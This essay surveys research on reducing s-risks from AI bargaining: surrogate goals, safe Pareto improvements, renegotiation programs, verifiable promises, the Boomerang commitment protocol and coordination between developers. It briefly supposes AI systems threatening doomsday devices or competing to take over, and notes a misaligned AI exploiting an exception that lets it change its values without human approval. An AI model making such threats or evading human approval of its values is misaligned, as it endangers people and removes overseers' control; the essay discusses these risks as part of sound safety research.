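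80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, gives s-risks a middling rating of "sometimes recommended". In an undated profile, it says that work on them could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knows of fewer good openings than for its top problems. It guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself, which is partly why it focuses on extinction. It also thinks fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks. That may mean that the best opportunities are still open, or that few people have found anything useful to do. 80,000 Hours advises newcomers to gain a good understanding of the area before they try to achieve anything substantial.

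The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that people with trustworthy AI assistants would be better placed to work on bargaining than we are, but gives several reasons not to leave everything to them:

- People may lose control of an AI before they have any trustworthy assistants. How that AI treats threats would then depend on what its makers did early on.
- Even trustworthy early systems will have to bargain over the design of their successors, and could pass on bad habits.
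- Competition may push developers straight to very capable systems, without a series of helpers on the way.
- Later decision-makers may have very little time.
- Knowing how hard it is to prevent conflict would help people plan for a world with several powerful AI systems.

The reasons that concern early decisions seem the most persuasive, because developers will make those decisions whether or not they have thought about threats. These reasons justify some research now, though the research may not succeed.

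### A goal that exists to be threatened

The most developed proposal is the *surrogate goal*. An agent adopts an extra goal that matters little in itself, so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent really cares about. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the name in 2017.

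In Baumann's example of Alice, whom Bob may threaten to kill unless she pays, the proposal works like this:

1. Alice adopts a new goal of preventing the existence of any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres don't occur by chance, so the goal hardly affects the rest of her life.
2. She proves to Bob that she now cares about the sphere at least as much as about her life.
3. Bob threatens to make a sphere instead of threatening to kill her.
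4. Alice is as likely to pay as before. If she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, the world contains one more platinum sphere and Alice is still alive.

Surrogate goals only change what happens when extortion fails, and don't stop extortion itself. A person might find it very hard to acquire a goal like this, but a developer could build one into an AI from the start.

The example of the gang that threatens to torture its prisoners shows why Alice has to yield as readily to the new threat as to the old one. Each payment from the relief organisation was worth 10 to the gang. Suppose the organisation uses software with a surrogate goal to negotiate.

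| Threat | Chance of payment | Cost to the gang of carrying it out | Gang's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Torture** | 10% | 1 | 0.10 |
| **Surrogate** | 5% | 1 | −0.45 |
| **Surrogate** | 10% | 1 | 0.10 |
| **Surrogate** | 10% | 0.9 | 0.19 |

If the software pays less often because it knows the surrogate is harmless, the gang goes back to threatening the prisoners. If it pays equally often, the gang has no preference between the two threats, and a slightly cheaper surrogate is enough to make the gang switch. Over a hundred threats, the organisation would still pay ten times, losing 100 in all, but its ninety refusals would no longer lead to torture, which would have added 18,000 to its losses.

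### Choosing the right surrogate

Baumann wants a surrogate goal to be *threatener-neutral*, meaning that adopting it makes threats neither more nor less attractive to threateners. More profitable threats would be more common, while if threats became less profitable, threateners might punish anyone who adopted a surrogate goal, just as they might punish firm refusal. Suppose the law imposes an expected penalty of 5 on anyone who threatens torture, but no penalty on threats to make spheres. A threat of torture is then worth 0.1 − 5 = −4.9 to the gang, so the law deters it. A surrogate threat is still worth 0.1, so a surrogate goal would bring back extortion that the law had stopped.

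The platinum sphere would probably fail this test in the other direction, because it would weigh nearly 900 kg and few extortionists could afford the metal. Baumann notes that advances in mining could change the cost, which may also differ between threateners. He suggests choosing a surrogate whose vulnerability rises and falls with that of the original goal.

A threatener usually knows better than the target how much he would lose by carrying out a threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models a case where only the threatener knows his losses from carrying out each threat, which can include damage to his reputation. Baumann finds that it is hard to keep a surrogate neutral while ensuring that threats target it. His *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* also lists private information among the main obstacles.

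Suppose one gang would lose 1 by carrying out torture and another would lose 3, and the organisation can't tell them apart. If it pays 15 per cent of the time, a threat of torture is worth 0.65 to the first gang and −1.05 to the second, so only the first makes threats. A surrogate that would lose them 2 to carry out wouldn't tempt either gang. If they would lose only 0.9, threatening it would be worth about 0.74 to both, which would deflect the first gang's threats but also lead the second gang to start making them. The organisation might accept this, since it would lose another 1.5 on average to the second gang but save 170 by preventing torture by the first, though society might still object to funding a second gang.

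Other details also cause problems. Bob could threaten Alice with both death and the sphere to make his threat as large as possible. Baumann suggests having Alice consider a larger sphere worse than a smaller one, so that Bob can make a bigger threat without threatening her life. Alice's relatives also want her to live, so a death threat puts pressure on the whole family. If each family member has a different surrogate goal, threatening Alice with her sphere puts pressure only on her, and Bob may prefer the death threat.

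Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal wouldn't want to keep it. Once Alice really cares about the sphere, she has a reason to protect it with another surrogate, or to remove the goal so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann answered that she could commit to keeping her new values, though he admitted it isn't clear how. An updateless agent might not need to change its values, because it could follow a policy of taking threats to the sphere seriously.

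### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. In a typical case, somebody threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business unless the user leaves a market. In the surrogate version, they threaten to burn the $100 instead. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with both kinds of threat and checked whether a model responded the same way to both threats in each scenario.

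Two methods worked much better than explaining the idea in a prompt. One was fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the desired behaviour. The other split the job into three separate requests. The model first checked whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The final request did not include the fact that the threat was harmless, so this could not lead the model to treat it less seriously.

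A surrogate goal could also distort a model's other decisions, for instance by making it go to great lengths to save banknotes from a fire. Oesterheld and colleagues tested for such side effects using scenarios without threats, scenarios with threats to do something pointless, and standard tests of ability and behaviour. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. Prompting and fine-tuning had strong undesirable effects in some tests on some models.

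These experiments show that software can imitate the target's half of a surrogate goal, but not that a threatener would believe it or switch to burning money. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, an obsolete model. Newer models may follow the instructions more reliably, but they may also be better at detecting that a threat wouldn't harm them.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A *safe Pareto improvement*, or SPI, is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Formally, if the parties would have used strategies p and the change replaces these with f(p), every party must do at least as well under f(p) as under p, for every p in the set considered.

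Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term in a 2022 paper on people who send representatives to play a game for them. The people can agree beforehand to change what their representatives want. They don't know how the representatives will play, but they assume that representatives ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. If every outcome of the resulting game is at least as good for everyone as the matching outcome of the original game, the change is safe. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the idea to a friend who has to choose which of two games two players will play tomorrow, without knowing how they would play either one.

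Parties can agree on an SPI even if they disagree about what is fair or who would have given way. Several earlier proposals failed because of such disagreements.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda gives the example of two AI systems, A and B, negotiating over whose values a powerful successor will have. A's program is to demand 50 per cent whatever happens. B's is to demand 80 per cent and trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 per cent, so B triggers the device.

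Now suppose each system submits a *renegotiation program* instead. If the other side hasn't submitted one, the program behaves as before. If both sides have, each program makes the same demand as before. If those demands clash, each proposes that both systems try to take over without using doomsday devices. The proposals match, so the systems compete without the devices. The table adds invented payoffs, with A's first, and two other ways the negotiation might have gone.

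| | Original programs | With renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 50, B demands 80** | −1,000, −1,000 | 20, 20 |
| **A accepts 20, B demands 80** | 20, 80 | 20, 80 |
| **A and B each demand 50** | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

Renegotiation changes only the first row, which it improves for both sides. The contest could still kill a great many people, so a better fallback would be to simulate the war and accept the result. The Center mentions single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies, as a historical precedent.

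### Cheaper conflict and bolder demands

The table assumes that the systems would make the same demands with or without the fallback. But if a clash would do less harm, each system has more reason to risk one.

In the earlier game, where two parties could each demand 60 out of 100 or yield, they clashed once in 225 plays and got 49.3 each on average. Suppose a fallback means that each gets 30 after a clash, instead of losing 100. If x is again the chance that the other party demands 60, demanding and yielding are equally good when

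60(1 − x) + 30x = 50(1 − x) + 40x

so x is one half. The parties now clash one time in four, and each gets 45 on average, which is less than before. A change that was safe for any fixed pair of strategies has left both worse off because it changed the strategies. Bystanders would also lose if they suffered more than about a fifty-sixth as much in the milder contest as in the war it replaced.

The Center discusses two conditions that could prevent this. *Participation independence* requires an agent to demand the same amount whether or not the other side joins the SPI. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known that the other side wouldn't join. An agent that always demands 60, but would have demanded only 50 with that knowledge, meets the first condition but not the second. If the other side then doesn't join, the higher demand could lead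 to a real war. Researchers haven't settled whether an agent needs to meet the second, stricter condition.

### Would each side choose to take part?

An SPI makes everyone at least as well off if everyone uses it, but some parties may still not want to use it. The parties may also prefer different SPIs. If A insists on a simulated war as the fallback and B insists on drawing lots, their proposals don't match and B still triggers the device.

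In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study agents that act through programs that can respond to each other's code. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to use an SPI that guarantees every agent at least what it would get by fully giving in to the other side's demand. In the example, A would get at least 20 and B at least 50.

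The proof relies on each side offering a range of fallbacks, none of which gives the other side more than it would have got by giving in. A will accept any fallback that leaves B with at most 50, and B will accept any that leaves A with at most 20. Both ranges include the outcome in which A gets 20 and B gets 50, so they can agree on it even if each would have preferred a different fallback. They waste 30 units, but neither gains by holding out. Yudkowsky's shrinking counteroffers work in a similar way.

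According to the Center, the result rests on three main assumptions:

- The agents choose their commitments independently. Unpublished work suggests that the argument may survive without this, but the Center wants to check what happens when one side moves first.
- No agent expects a rival who refuses the SPI to bargain harder against those who accept it. This is reasonable if bargaining harder would cost the rival its fallback. But a rival that fears being exploited might ignore such details and respond only to whether an agent uses SPIs at all.
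- Each agent can check what the other would have done in different circumstances.

The last assumption may be the hardest to satisfy. A human negotiator can show that she is demanding 60 per cent, but she can't easily prove that she would have demanded the same if the other side had refused to take part. Clippy stayed out of bargaining with Friendly for this reason. Surrogate goals might avoid the problem if an AI could show that its goals had changed and that it had full authority to bargain, because others would then only have to check the change.

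The Center also found that one of the paper's algorithms is flawed because it offers a fallback even to rivals who bargain more aggressively. The Center thinks the fix is straightforward but hasn't yet confirmed this formally.

Oesterheld has raised a more basic difficulty, which he calls a gap in the justification for SPIs. Even if a new strategy beats the one an agent would otherwise have used, the agent shouldn't necessarily adopt it, because a third strategy might be better still. With a surrogate goal, the relief organisation pays 10 one time in ten, so it loses an average of 1 per threat, which is far better than its original position. But if a policy of never paying would deter the gang completely, the organisation should adopt that policy instead, because it would lose nothing.

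DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close this gap by finding a change that helps the agents whatever strategies they start from. Another response is to adopt the surrogate goal first and choose a bargaining policy afterwards, but an agent that can foresee both decisions may not be willing to separate them.

### Agreements that outsiders can check

Changing an AI's goals in a way that a rival can verify requires a lot of access to its workings. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for SPIs that depend only on promises about visible behaviour, which a court or another observer could check afterwards.

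In their example, melting ice has opened a sea passage between two countries. Each can send its navy or make a diplomatic claim, and can claim either the whole passage or just the disputed part. Claiming the whole passage alone would cause an outcry, so by default both claim only the disputed part. If both send their navies, they fight.

The countries can agree to play a *token game* first. Each writes "navy" or "announce" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The words do nothing by themselves, but the countries have promised to respond to each combination with a particular lottery over real actions. The table shows the payoffs, with the first country's listed first.

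| Choices | By default | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Both announce** | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| **First sends its navy, second announces** | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| **Both send their navies** | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the token game has the same structure as the original and the countries have no reason to play it differently. (The published paper has −5.5 in the last row, but its formula gives −4.) If "navy" is written on both papers, a coin toss between war and joint control would give an average payoff of −4, so the agreement would halve the chance of war in that case.

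Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments and bets with outsiders. They imagine two drivers who each dare one time in six, so that both dare one time in 36. If both dared, they would crash and each would get −9. Under the new scheme, they write their choices on paper instead. If both write "dare", they choose an outcome worth 6 in total instead of crashing, and pay 24 to an outsider who has bought the right to this money, so each still ends up with −9. The outsider would pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, for that right, and the drivers share the proceeds. The same loss still deters the drivers from daring, but it now comes from a payment to someone else, and nothing is destroyed.

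This idea is appealing for s-risks, but it works only if the parties can make a payment that hurts them as much as the disaster would. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can transfer unlimited value without loss, but there may be no payment large enough to replace a threat of torment. An outsider who profits when both sides are aggressive would also have a reason to provoke them, though in the model the outsider can't influence play.

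They tested several methods on 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Token games with payments produced SPIs much more often than earlier methods did, and the gains were larger. Payments also made it harder for the players to choose among the available SPIs, because the players could argue over how to split the gains. The payoffs in these games were random numbers, so the results are only weak evidence of how often real conflicts would allow an SPI.

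### Keeping the option open

The Center thinks capable AI systems will probably use SPIs without special help. It worries about *lock-out*, in which early decisions by people or machines make SPIs impossible or unattractive later. A system might make a crude, irreversible commitment before anyone has considered the alternatives. A ban on changing its values without human approval could also prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war left nobody to approve one. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans, though a misaligned AI might try to exploit this exception.

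The Center plans to test whether current models misunderstand SPIs, reason badly about them, or recommend commitments that would rule them out. In its agenda, it links to one preliminary example and says that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, but it bases this on its researchers' experience, not on a systematic test. It expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes situations, and isn't sure that results from today's models will apply to later ones.

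Attempts to prevent lock-out could also backfire. A model that had learned to avoid hasty commitments might put off the commitments that SPIs need. Delay would be a particular problem for surrogate goals, which arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. The Center therefore focuses on narrow, clear mistakes rather than trying to change how models bargain in general. This precaution seems sensible, but it limits how much the work can achieve.

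### Commitments that can still be taken back

Another approach is to slow down the commitment race. Under a protocol called Boomerang, every commitment has a trial period before it becomes binding. During that period, each party secretly registers a final decision to keep or cancel its commitment. Only the party that committed later may make this decision depend on what the party that committed first does.

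Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other. If both keep going, each gets −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −20 and the other gets 10. One second into the race, Alice commits to keep going. Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. Ordinarily they would crash. But if commitments have a one-minute trial period, Bob can register a decision to cancel his if Alice keeps hers, and then he swerves.

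Alice and Bob may be able to do even better. Bob could offer that, if Alice stops, he will stop too, admit that she is the braver driver and pay her 1. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would get −1 instead of −20. The protocol needs an extra rule that lets Alice's decision depend on whether Bob keeps this later promise.

The trial period gives parties time to notice that their commitments conflict, which is useful when the conflict isn't obvious. But Bob may still refuse to cancel because he hopes Alice will back down or wants a reputation for ruthlessness. Either driver could also make a binding commitment outside Boomerang, so it would work only if nearly everyone used it and had no equally believable way to commit elsewhere. Persuading powerful rivals to accept that may be about as hard as persuading them not to race.

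### Why developers may have to settle it

Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that developers can't safely leave it to their AI systems to prevent conflict. Two systems with different standards of fairness could try to agree on a common one. But each possible standard favours one of them, so they would have to bargain over which to use, and could again disagree about what is fair. More intelligent systems wouldn't necessarily resolve this, especially if training had already fixed their preferences.

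People from different societies also learn different standards. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Torges cites research in which Western students offered 42 to 48 per cent on average, while the averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Most studies found that people cooperated less in games with people from other cultures than with people from their own. Torges considers this finding weak evidence, since the players may simply have distrusted strangers.

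Developers may find it easier to agree than their systems would, because developers know less about which standard would favour them. Suppose one standard would give A's system 60 units and B's 40, and another would do the reverse. Systems that know which standard favours them have 20 units to argue over. A developer who is only 55 per cent sure that the first standard favours her system expects it to get 51 units under that standard and 49 under the other. She has little reason to insist on the first standard, and a strong reason to avoid a war that would destroy everything.

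Torges sees two main ways for developers to cooperate. They could train their systems in compatible ways, for example by agreeing on the rewards and the kinds of opponents they use in training, or they could build a single system together. A joint system would remove bargaining between systems, but the developers would have to agree on its goals, and everyone would depend on whoever controlled it.

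If one developer is clearly ahead, the other can adopt its standard. In a close race, each may lock in a standard before learning what the other has chosen. Agreement isn't guaranteed in either case. Developers might also end up with compatible systems by accident, perhaps because they all buy the same bargaining software. Torges convinces me that good intentions and clever machines may not be enough, but his argument gives less reason to think that developers in a close race will do better.

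### Broader measures

DiGiovanni distinguishes targeted efforts, such as research on AI designs that avoid destructive conflict, from broad ones, such as building stable political institutions that encourage compromise. Broad efforts could improve many different futures, including ones nobody has thought of. They also change more things at once, so cluelessness is a more serious problem for them.

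One broad measure is to keep malevolent people out of power. Independent courts, term limits and rules against giving one person control of a powerful AI could help. Most people already have other reasons to want these safeguards. Testing candidates for malevolence would be riskier, because whoever ran the test could use it to exclude their opponents.

Many of these measures would affect the risk of extinction too.

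| Measure | Likely effect on s-risks | Likely effect on extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation between AI developers** | Fewer wars and executed threats | Lower, since such wars could kill everyone |
| **Keeping malevolent people from power** | Less deliberate cruelty | Probably lower |
| **Surrogate goals** | Less harm when threats fail | Lower only where the threat was to kill |
| **Giving AI humane goals** | Less indifference, but possibly more near misses and more targets for blackmail | Lower |
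| **Disaster shelters** | More likely that both good and terrible futures happen | Lower |

Cooperation between developers and limits on malevolent rulers look like the best options for people who worry about both risks. Surrogate goals appeal mainly to people who give suffering special weight, though these goals would also make some deadly threats harmless.

Work to give AI systems humane goals is the hardest case. DiGiovanni thinks success would be neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent s-risks from AI. Partial success could even produce the mixture of humane and ruthless systems in which blackmail is most likely. But an AI that doesn't care about anyone is a serious danger in itself, so these problems are a reason to prepare for partial success rather than to oppose the work. Surrogate goals could help with that preparation.

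The two kinds of work also compete for people and money. The Center's overview suggests that preventing only the worst conflicts should be easier than making AI go well in every respect. But it adds that preventing those conflicts after other safety work has failed might be harder than making that failure less likely.

A project that reduces both risks can be worth choosing even if it isn't the best way to reduce either. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, the chance of a terrible future is 1 per cent, and B equals G. Under the earlier formula, an agreement between developers that lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and the chance of a terrible future by 0.05 points gains slightly more than a project that lowers only the chance of a terrible future, by 0.1 points. If B were ten times G, the second project would gain nearly twice as much as the agreement.
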